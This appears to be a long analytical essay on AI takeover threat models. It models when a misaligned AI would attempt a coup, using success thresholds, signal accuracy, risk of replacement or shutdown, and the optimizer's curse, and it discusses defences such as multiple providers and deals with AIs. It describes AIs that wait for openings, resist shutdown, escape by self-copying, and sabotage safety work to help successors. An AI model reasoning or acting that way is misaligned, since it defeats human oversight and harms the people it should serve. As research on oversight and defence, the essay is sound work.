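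### More information can lower either rate

In the example, better information raised both rates, but that depended on the numbers chosen. A calibrated agent's estimates must average to the random-moment rate, so new information can spread them out, raising some and lowering others, without changing their average. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) points out that the laws of probability put no other restriction on how the estimates are spread. Whether the agent acts depends on which side of its threshold an estimate falls.

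Suppose an agent faces 100 moments that all look like even bets. It acts whenever its chance of success is at least 40%, so it makes 100 attempts and wins 50. Then it learns to tell the moments apart, and finds that half offer a 30% chance and half a 70% chance. It now declines the 30% chances, giving up 15 victories and avoiding 35 defeats. It wins 35 of its 50 remaining attempts, so its success rate rises from 50% to 70%, while the unconditional odds, which count all 100 moments, fall from 50% to 35%.

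The success rate can fall instead. Suppose ten moments have a 90% chance of success and the other ninety have a 30% chance. The agent attempts only at the ten and wins nine. With better information, it learns that half of the ninety have a 45% chance and half have a 15% chance. The 45% moments are above its threshold for acting, so attempts rise from 10 to 55 and successes from 9 to about 29. The success rate drops from 90% to about 53%, even though the agent wins more than three times as often.

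| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate given an attempt | Unconditional odds per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moments look like 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Split into 30% and 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 35% |
| Ten at 90%, ninety at 30% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| The ninety split into 45% and 15% | 55 | about 29 | about 53% | about 29% |

Whether new information raises or lowers the number of successes depends on what the agent would have done without it. If the agent would have attempted anyway, learning more can only lead it to cancel attempts, so the number of successes falls or stays the same. When it would have held back, learning more can only add attempts, and the success rate falls if these are less likely to succeed than the old ones.

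The 95% signal cancels some attempts and adds others. Suppose the 80% signal is the 95% signal with one reading in six reversed at random, which gives exactly 80% accuracy. Removing those reversals cancels about 13 of the original 32 attempts, nearly all of which would have failed. It also adds about 4 attempts, of which 3 succeed. The unconditional odds rise because the added attempts produce more successes than the cancelled ones would have.

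The number of attempts can also rise and then fall as information improves. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She convicts nobody if she has no other evidence, and 30% of defendants if she has complete evidence. But if a prosecutor designs the investigation to maximize convictions, and has to report its results honestly, she convicts 60%, half of whom are innocent. Similarly, suppose an agent knows that 30% of moments are winnable and makes an attempt when its chance of winning is at least 50%. It makes no attempts if it has no other information, attempts at up to 60% of moments if it has partial information, and attempts at 30% if it has complete information. An AI with middling information could therefore make more attempts, and lose more of them, than a worse-informed or better-informed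 one.

The agent never expects to lose by learning more. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) give the standard reason, that an agent maximising expected value can ignore any information that doesn't help. A gain of 3 from success and a loss of 2 from failure give the 40% threshold. With those payoffs, the agent expects a total gain of 50 from 100 even bets, and 75 once the bets are split into 30% and 70% chances. So the same information makes the AI better off and a takeover less likely.

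An AI that knows more than a human plotter may still not be better informed for every decision. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) sets out the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every possible decision if and only if adding noise to the first could produce the second. The 95% signal meets this condition relative to the 80% one, but an AI's knowledge may not meet it relative to a colonel's. The AI may have read every email in the defence ministry, while the colonel has known the tank commander for twenty years. Adding noise to either kind of knowledge would not produce the other. If the outcome depends on the tank commander, the colonel may be the better judge of when to act.

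### How accurate could the signal get?

An AI could improve its signal by combining many independent clues, meaning clues whose errors are unrelated. In the base example, a majority vote among five such clues, each right 80% of the time, would give the right answer about 94% of the time, and a vote among seven would do so about 97% of the time. Tamuz shows that the chance of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially as independent clues accumulate. But political clues are rarely independent. If ten officers all expect a coup to fail because they heard the same rumour, reading all their messages gives an AI only one clue.

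The AI would also have to learn to interpret political clues. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, expects strategic planning to come somewhat later than coding and mathematics (AXRP podcast, episode 46, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). His reason is that developers can check code and proofs automatically, whereas political plans play out in a complicated society and their results take time to appear. He thinks persuasion may come sooner, since AI systems train on many conversations that show what persuades people. An AI might therefore be good at influencing officers before it is good at judging when to move against them.

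Some of the uncertainty may be impossible for any intelligence to remove. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until prediction fails. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely would extend the forecast by only one bounce.

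Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They consider the question partly unsolved and accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But if they are right, the remaining uncertainty could be a problem for an AI planning a takeover, since the outcome may depend on how a few frightened people react to a situation they have never faced before.

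Suppose 40 of the 100 moments are favourable, but an attempt at one of them succeeds only if people react the right way, which they do half the time, and nobody can tell in advance when. At the other 60 moments, an attempt always fails. The random-moment rate is still 20%. An AI that knows everything knowable and has a 40% threshold attempts at all 40 favourable moments and wins 20. Its unconditional odds are then as high as they can be, but its success rate is still only 50%, the same as the coup plotters'. If its threshold were 60%, it would never make an attempt. People who expect an AI to wait until it is nearly certain to win are assuming that it can become nearly certain.

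Researchers disagree about how much intelligence helps with this kind of problem. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that it matters less over long horizons, where detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests another explanation, that political and business leaders also need qualities such as charisma. It concludes that intelligence still gives some advantage amid chaos, though perhaps a smaller one than people expect.

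A capable planner can also avoid relying on what it can't predict. AI Impacts notes that a skilled pinball player can hit the ball so that it misses the most chaotic parts of the board. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong similarly argues that an AI that only answers questions, if asked to solve a problem, would propose plans that don't require predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence, but denies that those limits would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

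This is a strong reply, but it changes the question. A plan that works however the officers react lets the AI succeed at moments when a colonel's plan would fail, though it doesn't help the AI find the moments when a colonel's plan would succeed.

### Finding openings and creating them

Human plotters already create some of their openings. If a coup is a coordination game, as Naunihal Singh argues, plotters gain by looking as if they have already won. Davidson describes how they seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or gather the top commanders in a room and declare that everyone there has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support for the coup. A small part of the army can so defeat a much larger part that would have resisted if its members had known how many others also opposed the coup.

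Whether a moment is winnable therefore depends on the plotter as well as the country. A general with a radio station can have a winnable moment on an afternoon when a captain without one would have no chance.

*AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove the main obstacle to creating such openings. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. An army of machines that obeys one person would remove that check. The report describes three ways this could happen: leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in secret loyalties that auditors fail to find, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

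Plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army. The report notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson suggests that it might be enough for 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. The report also considers how a group could hack military systems, or secretly build a force in automated factories. In one of its scenarios, officers take over an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. Because the plotters control what other officers hear, they don't need to predict what those officers will believe.

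An AI acting for itself would have the same reason as human plotters to want machines to replace soldiers. It might even let people seize power first. According to the report, coup leaders could win with the help of AI systems that only seem loyal, and then lose power to those systems.

Removing people can raise the random-moment rate. Suppose a coup needs four commanders, each of whom would independently cooperate at two-thirds of moments. All four would cooperate at about 20 moments in 100. If obedient machines replace two of the commanders, about 44 moments in 100 are winnable. With the original 80% signal and 40% threshold, the plotter then makes about 47 attempts and wins about 36. The unconditional odds are therefore about 36% per moment, nearly twice the 19% for a plotter with the 95% signal when only 20 moments in 100 are winnable.

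The effect is this large only if the commanders decide independently. If all four always made the same choice, 67 moments in 100 would be winnable, and replacing two of them would not change that. Real commanders watch one another closely, so replacing a few of them probably helps less than calculated. This caveat does not apply to replacing all four, because no commander would be left to refuse.

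The first account of "better openings" covered both an AI that sees more and an AI that can do more, but only an AI that can do more can go beyond the ceiling. The estimate that coups at random moments would succeed 15% to 40% of the time is neither a ceiling nor a floor for an AI. An AI may have means that no colonel has, but one that controls some servers and no weapons could have far fewer winnable moments than a colonel with a tank regiment, however well it understands the situation.

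The threat in the Forethought report is similarly conditional. All three routes require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the routes through open or secret loyalty also require AI to be in use in governments and armies. The number of opportunities an AI has depends partly on what people have already handed over to it.

### Defenders can change the numbers too

Daniel Filan, who interviews Davidson on the podcast, objects that other people could use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answers that defenders may not have AI as good as the plotters', or may be unable to install it where it matters. For example, outsiders can't load their own software onto military robots that the government controls. If an AI is attempting the takeover, defenders who rely on copies of the same system may also be relying on the attacker.

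To prevent both problems, the report recommends that AI developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups and that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, so that a single flaw or hidden loyalty cannot compromise everything. It also proposes using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before AI with strong hacking abilities becomes widespread. Davidson adds that armies already worry about spies and would review the designs they receive. A future military might also run on hundreds of specialised systems, and he thinks it could be very hard for one AI to make sure it secretly controls them all.

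These measures reduce the number of winnable moments, which can outweigh a large improvement in the AI's information. Suppose defenders halve the winnable moments from 20 to 10, while the accuracy of the AI's signal improves from 80% to 95%. The AI now makes 14 attempts and wins 9.5 of them on average. Its success rate per attempt rises from 50% to 68%, but the unconditional odds of a takeover fall from 16% to 9.5%.

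Defenders can also try to keep the AI ignorant, for instance by hiding how they monitor it. In the base example, the AI stops making attempts if secrecy brings its accuracy below 73%. But secrecy can backfire when the average moment already looks good enough for an attempt. The agent that saw 100 even bets made an attempt at every one because it couldn't tell the strong defences from the weak ones. Showing it which moments were 30% chances would have prevented half of its attempts and 15 of its 50 successes.

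The AI would have to believe what the defenders show it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the side providing information reports it honestly, but defenders have a strong incentive to exaggerate their strength. An AI that knows this would discount their claims unless it could check them. Defenders also can't tell whether secrecy or openness is safer unless they know whether the AI's average estimate is above or below its threshold, and they may know neither number.

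## Adjust for stakes, waiting and pressure to act early

In the examples so far, the AI had a colonel's task and a 40% attempt threshold. These assumptions need not hold for an AI takeover, because lasting control over human affairs is much harder to get than a presidential palace, and an AI has different things to lose. A harder task and a more demanding agent change the rates in different ways, though people sometimes describe both as "stricter conditions". An AI that expects nothing good from holding back may also accept lower odds than any colonel would. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

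### A harder task

A coup can succeed under the seven-day rule by achieving far less than an AI takeover requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, once imagined an AI about as clever as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but gets only North Korea before people stop it. That could count as a success under the seven-day rule, even though the AI failed to take over the world.

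Suppose only one in ten of the moments good enough for a coup is also good enough for a takeover, so winnable moments fall from 20 in 100 to 2. The signal that is right 80% of the time is then no use to an agent that acts only when its chance of success is at least 40%. It reads "go" at 1.6 of the 2 winnable moments and at 19.6 of the other 98, so a "go" means only a 7.5% chance of success. Even if the signal is right 95% of the time, the chance is only 28%. The agent attempts a takeover only if the signal is right about 97% of the time, up from 73% when 20 moments were winnable.

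A signal that is right 99% of the time meets that threshold. In 100 moments, it reads "go" at an average of 1.98 winnable moments and 0.98 unwinnable ones, which leads to about 3 attempts and 2 successes.

| Task and signal | Winnable moments | Attempts | Successes | Success rate given an attempt | Unconditional odds per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup, 80% signal | 20 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 16% |
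| Coup, 99% signal | 20 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 96% | 20% |
| Takeover, 80% or 95% signal | 2 | 0 | 0 | none to measure | 0% |
| Takeover, 99% signal | 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2% |

The AI in the last row has a higher success rate than the human plotter in the first, but it gains power at 2% of moments, compared with 16% for the human. If the AI had the same signal but a task only as hard as a colonel's, as in the second row, 96% of its attempts would succeed. The harder task lowers that rate, which stays above 50% only because the signal is so good.

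### What the AI gets if it holds back

Strictness also depends on what the agent expects from cooperating. If a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0, the minimum percentage chance of success it needs before attempting takeover equals the value it expects from cooperating. An AI that expects 95 from cooperating needs a 95% chance, while an equally capable and well-informed AI that expects 5, because its developer will soon replace it, needs only a 5% chance.

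The AI with the 99% signal has a 67% chance of success after a "go". If its threshold is 95%, it never attempts a takeover, and the unconditional odds are zero. If its threshold is 5%, it acts on every "go" and wins twice in 100 moments, as it did with a threshold of 40%. The low threshold makes more difference to the AI with the 80% signal, which has a 7.5% chance of success after a "go". It now makes about 21 attempts in 100 moments and wins 1.6 of them. Its success rate is a ninth of the better-informed AI's, but its unconditional odds are nearly as high, so a long record of failed attempts would not show that it was safe.

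What an AI expects from cooperating depends partly on what people offer it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) starts with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it pursues this goal openly while humans are in charge, they will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Offering it resources in return for cooperation would give it something to lose, but an AI that values every extra paperclip equally and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success will hold out for more than half the resources in the universe. It also might not believe the offer.

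Forethought therefore suggests training AIs so that additional resources matter less and less to them. In its main example, the AI's utility from having w dollars is

1 − e^(−0.01w)

This rises quickly at first and can never exceed 1, however rich the AI gets. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance humans would keep their promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is enough to stop it rebelling. To this AI, $394 is worth about 98% as much as the whole universe, so a 51% chance of getting the money is worth slightly more than a 50% chance of getting the universe.

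The AI's threshold is the value of the money times the chance of getting it, so no sum, however large, can raise the threshold above the AI's confidence that it will be paid. If the AI were 95% sure of being paid, the same $394 would raise its threshold to about 93%. Forethought accepts that an AI more confident of winning than of being paid will still rebel. The proposal is for earlier and weaker AIs, and it depends on developers instilling the right attitude to money in a system whose other goals they got wrong. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about this, because a wide range of attitudes to risk would work.

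Commenters on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagreed about what an ambitious AI would gain by cooperating without such a scheme. One expected it to gain almost nothing, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and we could not convincingly promise it a share of the future. Another argued that an AI could sell its labour, save the proceeds and lawfully buy a huge number of paperclips, without the cost and danger of a war. On this view, takeover could become easier without becoming more attractive, because its advantage over compromise may shrink at the same time.

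The second commenter's argument works only if an AI can own things. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that AIs are not legal persons, so they can't directly rely on courts to enforce contracts. A schemer is, roughly, a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically. Redwood proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for an AI and spend it as the AI wished, within limits. Until something like that exists, the pessimistic commenter is probably closer to the truth about an AI with ambitious goals.

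The prize can also be worth less than 100. The same framework essay compares some takeovers to conquering a flourishing kingdom by nuking it, which leaves the conqueror a wasteland. It adds that an AI that needs help from AIs with different values will probably have to share the prize. If our soon-to-be-replaced AI would get only a quarter of it, success is worth 25 to it and cooperation is still worth 5, so it needs a 20% chance of success to justify an attempt, instead of 5%.

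### Modest goals

An agent with modest goals can often achieve them without taking over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that this plan loses its appeal if there is even a 1% chance that it gets the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. If the AI is already 99.9% sure of having its paperclip if it cooperates, a takeover needs at least a 99.9% chance of success to be worth trying. A 99% chance would be too low for this AI, though most coup plotters would gladly accept it.

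However, a modest goal raises the threshold only if the AI expects to achieve it without rebelling. An AI that wants only to keep running for another year has almost no reason to rebel if its developer plans to run it for two. If the developer plans to delete it next week, cooperating is worth almost nothing to it and its threshold is close to zero. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that easily satisfied desires become dangerous only when circumventing the developers is the best way to satisfy them, and proposes that developers satisfy them first.

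Even a desperate AI with modest goals may have better options than a takeover. It could gain the extra year at much less risk by copying itself to a server abroad. Forethought has a similar worry about AIs that care too little about large sums, which would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success but forgo a 51% chance of $394. Modest goals may therefore lead to many thefts and escapes but few attempts to seize control. Those thefts and escapes would be alarming, but they are not takeover attempts, so it would be a mistake to count their success rate as a takeover success rate.

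### How much waiting is worth

An AI with a high threshold isn't necessarily safe, since it may only be waiting. To see how much difference this makes, give the AI perfect information, so that it attempts at every winnable moment and no others, and suppose that each moment has a 2% chance of being winnable, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one opening in 50 moments is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

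The AI's chances have risen from 2% to nearly two thirds without it becoming any more capable. This is why people worry so much about a patient AI, but the result depends heavily on the AI still being around at the fiftieth moment.

Suppose that after each moment there is a 10% risk that the AI's developer replaces it. Each moment then has a 2% chance of an opening, a 9.8% chance of no opening followed by replacement, and an 88.2% chance that the AI continues to the next moment. The probability that an opening comes before replacement is 2 / (2 + 9.8), or about 17%, even if the AI is willing to wait indefinitely.

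| Risk of replacement after each moment | Chance of an opening within 50 moments | Chance of an opening with no limit on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 52% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |

These are the odds for one AI. If each replacement also wants to take over and is equally good at spotting openings, the chance that some AI in the line gets an opening within 50 moments is again 64%. In a Redwood Research story about two successive models at the same company, the first, in March 2028, is misaligned but sees no opportunity worth the risk and never attempts a takeover. Its successor goes into use that December, which eventually leads to one.

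The 64% also assumes that the AI gets an independent chance at every moment. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the defences have a lasting weakness, which the AI can exploit whenever it likes, and a 98% chance that they have none. Waiting fifty moments then leaves the chance at 2%, because a weakness that is absent at the first moment is absent at all the others. If conditions change only once every ten moments, 50 moments contain five independent chances, and the figure is about 10%. The number of chances depends on how often conditions change, so an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human coup plotter does not get a thousand times as many openings.

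Real openings can be brief, like a president's trip abroad, or last for years, as an army's dependence on one supplier's AI could. Venezuela's unbroken run of failed coups may reflect lasting obstacles too. For an AI, it also matters whether its chances are rising or falling. Carlsmith notes that the first superintelligent AI would not arrive in today's world, because somewhat weaker AIs would already have been working on problems such as cybersecurity and the oversight of their successors. If defenders use those weaker AIs well, openings could close for good. But if people keep handing more of the economy and the army over to AI, later moments could be better for a takeover than earlier ones. An AI that expects its chances to improve has more reason to wait, provided that it expects to still be around.

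Waiting also changes which chances are worth taking. Suppose an AI can make only one attempt, and gets nothing if its developer replaces it first. Nine moments in ten offer a 5% chance of success, and one in ten offers 60%. If the risk of replacement between one moment and the next is 10%, an AI that turns down a 5% chance has about a 47% chance of reaching a 60% one. Waiting therefore gives it about a 28% chance of success (47% of 60%), so it turns down every 5% chance. If the risk of replacement is 90%, waiting gives it only about a 1% chance of success, so it takes whatever chance comes first.

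| Risk of replacement after each moment | Chance of an attempt | Success rate given an attempt | Unconditional odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 60% | 32% |
| 90% | 100% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The hurried AI is certain to make an attempt but only a third as likely to take power. Even if frequent replacement leads to more takeover attempts, it could make a successful takeover less likely.

### A model in which the AI acts now or never

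The January 2026 preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, by Denis Saklakov, models the pressure to act early more formally. The AI earns one unit of reward at each time step while it is running. Its discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much to the AI as the same reward now. While humans are in control, they shut the AI down with probability p at each step, and its rewards then stop for good.

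The AI can also confront the humans. Call the one-off cost of doing so K. (Saklakov writes C, which stands here for the loss from a failed attempt.) The AI gets no reward during the step in which it confronts them, but from then on it earns one unit per step with no risk of shutdown. Added up over all future steps, the two options are worth

staying under human control: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − K

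The AI prefers to confront whenever K is less than the first term of the second line minus the entire first line. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, staying is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − K, so the AI would give up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up to about 3.7 steps' worth. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not confront even if K were zero.

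In this model, the AI acts at the first step or never. All steps are alike, so if confrontation is ever worthwhile, waiting only exposes the AI to more risk of shutdown.

That result is correct, but it assumes that confrontation always succeeds. An AI that is certain to win can't improve its odds by waiting, and its success rate given an attempt is 100% by definition. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting raised the chance of success or lowered the cost, which is what coup plotters wait for. He also concludes that a misaligned AI will "almost inevitably" have an incentive to remove the off switch, but by his own figures this depends on the cost of confrontation. With γ at 0.99, a 1% risk and a cost of 50, the AI is better off avoiding confrontation.

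The model may understate the appeal of confrontation. The AI earns the same reward per step before and after confronting humans, so it gains only safety. An AI that wanted the world's resources for its own project would have a further motive.

The preprint doesn't let takeover attempts fail, but its model is easy to extend so that they can. Assume that an attempt carries no extra penalty, succeeds with a fixed probability and otherwise ends the AI's rewards. If γ is 0.99, a successful takeover is worth 99, so the AI does better by attempting one when the probability of success exceeds the value of staying divided by 99.

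| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of staying | Attempt threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | never attempts |
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% |

So an AI behaves like the one that expects 95 from cooperating if it trusts its overseers to leave it running, and much like the one that expects 5 if it thinks it will be gone in ten steps.

Nervous overseers can therefore provoke the attack they fear. If they raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step, the AI's threshold for attacking falls from 51% to 9%. An AI with a 30% chance of success would have waited before, but now it attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a security dilemma, in which humans fear that the AI will get the upper hand and the AI anticipates that they might shut it down. Raising the risk of shutdown is much less dangerous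 while the AI's chance of success is still low. An AI with a 5% chance still doesn't attack, and the humans are rid of it sooner.

Saklakov also treats the standoff as a game in which the humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain or break even by fighting, no stable peace is possible, because humans who understand its incentives will strike first. If it would lose by fighting, peace can last but isn't guaranteed. Saklakov compares this situation to an assurance game, in which mutual trust and mutual attack can each persist, so humans who wrongly suspect a peaceful AI may still start a fight with it. The argument assumes that both sides know each other's incentives. Saklakov acknowledges that working out an advanced AI's incentives could take more computing power than anyone has, so humans may have to decide whether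 to trust it without knowing which case they are in.

An AI may seem to be in a hurry because it expects to be shut down soon or because it doesn't care about the distant future, and the model treats these separately. With a 10% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold is 9% if γ is 0.99 but 58% if γ is 0.9, so the AI to worry about is one that cares about the distant future but expects to be shut down soon. Takeover protects an AI from shutdown, but its rewards come later, and an impatient AI gives those little weight. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes and may not have time to hack into more computers, however useful they would be.

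### Agents that cannot wait

Kokotajlo expected that most AIs too weak to take over would realise this and wait. The most plausible exception, he thought, was an AI whose values and situation gave it little to gain from waiting. It would escape and try to seize control despite knowing it had only a 1% chance of success, then get part of the way and fail. He put the probability of something like this at about 5%. On the scale from 0 to 100, the gamble makes sense only if holding back is worth less than 1 to the AI.

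He kept the figure low partly because he thought very few AIs would be both strong enough to do frightening damage and weak enough to fail. That range may be wider than he supposed. An AI could kill many people, or terrify a country, long before it could govern one. If AI systems spend years in that range, more of them will have the chance to try too early, which makes failed attempts before a successful one more likely.

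The early misaligned AIs that Redwood Research writes about are in almost the same position. They have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, and they should expect more capable models to make them obsolete. Yet the one in Redwood's story doesn't gamble, because it has a third option. It can help its successor, for instance by deliberately writing insecure software or doing poor safety research. This works only if the successor wins and then does something for the early AI's goals. If the early AI puts these chances at 20% and 10%, helping has a 2% chance of working, which beats a 1% gamble. If it thinks there is only a 2% chance that a victorious successor would care about its goals, the chance that helping works falls to 0.4%, and it should gamble.

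Redwood doubts that successors would be much use to an early AI. Two misaligned AIs may well have different goals, especially if each cares about itself, and developers can make a match less likely by changing how they train the next model. By this arithmetic, though, an early AI that expects no help from its successor has less reason to wait. Redwood proposes that developers make the AI a better offer, with a donation to the foundation in exchange for its honesty and help. An AI whose other prospects are worth 1 or 2 out of 100 should be fairly cheap to win over if it believes the offer and its goals are ones that people can afford and accept.

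Human plotters get into this position too. In 1971 Uganda's president, Milton Obote, was trying to remove Idi Amin from his command of the army, and Amin overthrew him first. Without a coup, Amin stood to lose his command and perhaps much more, so he had reason to accept odds that a secure general would have refused. His success is only one case, so we can infer little from it about how plotters in his position usually do.

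Coup records do not separate officers who chose their moment from officers who were running out of time. If half of all attempts came from patient plotters with a 70% chance and half from rushed ones with a 30% chance, the recorded success rate would be 50%, even though no single attempt had those odds. The mix could be quite different for AIs. An officer may keep his command for years and treat a purge as an emergency, whereas replacement is routine for an AI model and takes nine months in Redwood's story. If AIs mind being replaced, a larger share of their attempts could come from agents running out of time, and that would pull their success rate per attempt below that of human plotters, however clever the AIs were. But an AI can wait if it expects the next model to pursue the same goals, which Amin could hardly have expected of the next commander.

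## Decide how far to trust the agent's own estimate

Nearly every AI in the examples so far has judged its chances correctly, winning two attempts in three when it put them at 67%. If a real AI were that reliable, we could use its estimate of how likely a particular attempt was to succeed and ignore the coup record. But a real AI may misjudge its chances, and there are good reasons to expect it to misjudge them most at the moments it chooses to act.

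### When the agent's estimate beats the base rate

The case for using the AI's estimate is that it can reflect evidence about the particular attempt, which an average success rate leaves out. One plotter in the hundred-moment example had a 70% chance after a strong reading and a 41% chance after a weak one, and won half of its attempts overall. Someone who knows only that it is making an attempt should put its chances at 50%, but should change that to 70% on learning that the reading was strong. The 50% is then no longer useful, because it is only the average over strong and weak readings. A success rate taken from coups is even less informative, since it averages over hundreds of attempts by other people in other countries.

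This argument requires the AI to be calibrated and to know everything relevant that we know. Suppose overseers plant a fake opening to see whether the AI takes it. They know that the attempt will fail, whatever the AI believes. The AI can still be calibrated, because calibration only requires its estimates to be right on average. If it knows that one opening in ten is a trap, it can allow for that in its estimate, but the overseers know that this opening is a trap, so they can predict the outcome more accurately.

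The larger problem is that observers rarely see the AI's estimate of its chance of success. They see an attempt, and if the AI is rational, they can infer that its estimate was above the threshold at which it would act. This helps only if they know the threshold. An attempt is very bad news if the AI would act only with at least a 95% chance of success, but it might be almost hopeless if the AI would act with a 5% chance.

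An attempt is evidence about which kind of AI made it. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a threshold of 5% or 60%, and gets the same strong and weak readings as the plotter. With the 60% threshold, it acts at 10 moments in 100 and wins 7 times. With the 5% threshold, it acts at all 100, because even a moment without a "go" has about a 6% chance of success, and it wins 20 times. If we see an attempt, the chance that it came from the AI with the low threshold is 100 in 110, or 91%, and the chance that it succeeds is 27 in 110, or about 25%. We therefore can't infer from an attempt that the AI expected to win, because AIs with low thresholds try more often.

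### Why the best-looking moment disappoints

Even an AI with high standards and no general tendency to optimism can overestimate the opportunities it acts on. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if we estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, we should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be one where the error favoured the option.

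Their simplest illustration has three options, each worth zero. We estimate each one with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if we choose that option, we expect 0.85 on average but get zero.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best-looking one is then more likely to be the best. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler gave an expected disappointment of 0.54 when each option is truly one unit better than the next, and 0.07 when the gap is three units. (They had originally printed 0.22 and 0.00, because of an error in their simulation.)

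An AI that watches for a good moment is choosing among options in the same way. Suppose it considers 20 moments, each with a true 10% chance of success, and its estimates contain independent errors. Adding the errors to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. A 10% chance has log-odds of ln(1/9), or −2.20. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the AI will usually estimate the chance of success at between 4% and 23%.

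The largest of 20 such errors is 1.87 on average, so the best-looking moment has estimated log-odds of about −2.20 + 1.87 = −0.33, or a 42% chance. That is just above the 40% threshold, although the true chance is still 10%.

| Moments considered | Typical look of the best one | Chance that at least one looks like 40% or better | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 26% | 17% | 10% |
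| 20 | 42% | 53% | 10% |
| 100 | 58% | 98% | 10% |

An AI that assesses 20 moments with a 40% threshold attempts a takeover about 53% of the time. One attempt in ten succeeds, so its unconditional odds of success are about 5%. An AI with exact estimates would estimate its chances at 10% every time and never make an attempt. Bad judgement therefore raises the odds of a takeover from zero to 5%, and also produces many failed attempts.

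An AI that waits gets more chances to find a real opening, but it also gets more chances to be fooled by a false one. After a hundred looks, it is almost certain to have seen a false opening that looked real. This assumes that its errors at different moments are independent. If its only mistake is overrating its own hacking ability, that mistake affects every moment equally, and looking at more moments doesn't make it worse.

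### How an agent can correct for this

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The idea is to pull each estimate towards the average before comparing it with the threshold. In log-odds, and with bell-curve errors, the adjustment is

adjusted estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average)

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true log-odds across moments, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. In the 20-moment example the true chances are all the same, so s and w are both 0, every estimate shrinks to 10%, and the AI never makes an attempt.

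More realistically, the moments would differ. If s is 1, like e, then w is a half. The best-looking of the 20 moments now appears to offer about a 61% chance of success, but the adjustment lowers this to about 30%, so an AI with a 40% threshold would not act. The moment is still better than a typical one, but by much less than it appeared.

A good reasoner would know all this, so it is fair to object that the optimizer's curse need not be a permanent weakness of AI plotters. But the formula needs a value for e. A weather forecaster can measure her errors by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather, while an AI planning its first takeover has no previous takeovers to check against. It could measure its errors in predicting elections, markets or war games and hope that they are about as large in this case. If it assumes that e is 0.5 when e is really 1, it sets w at 0.8, adjusts the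 61% only to about 48%, and makes the attempt.

### When many agents look at the same moment

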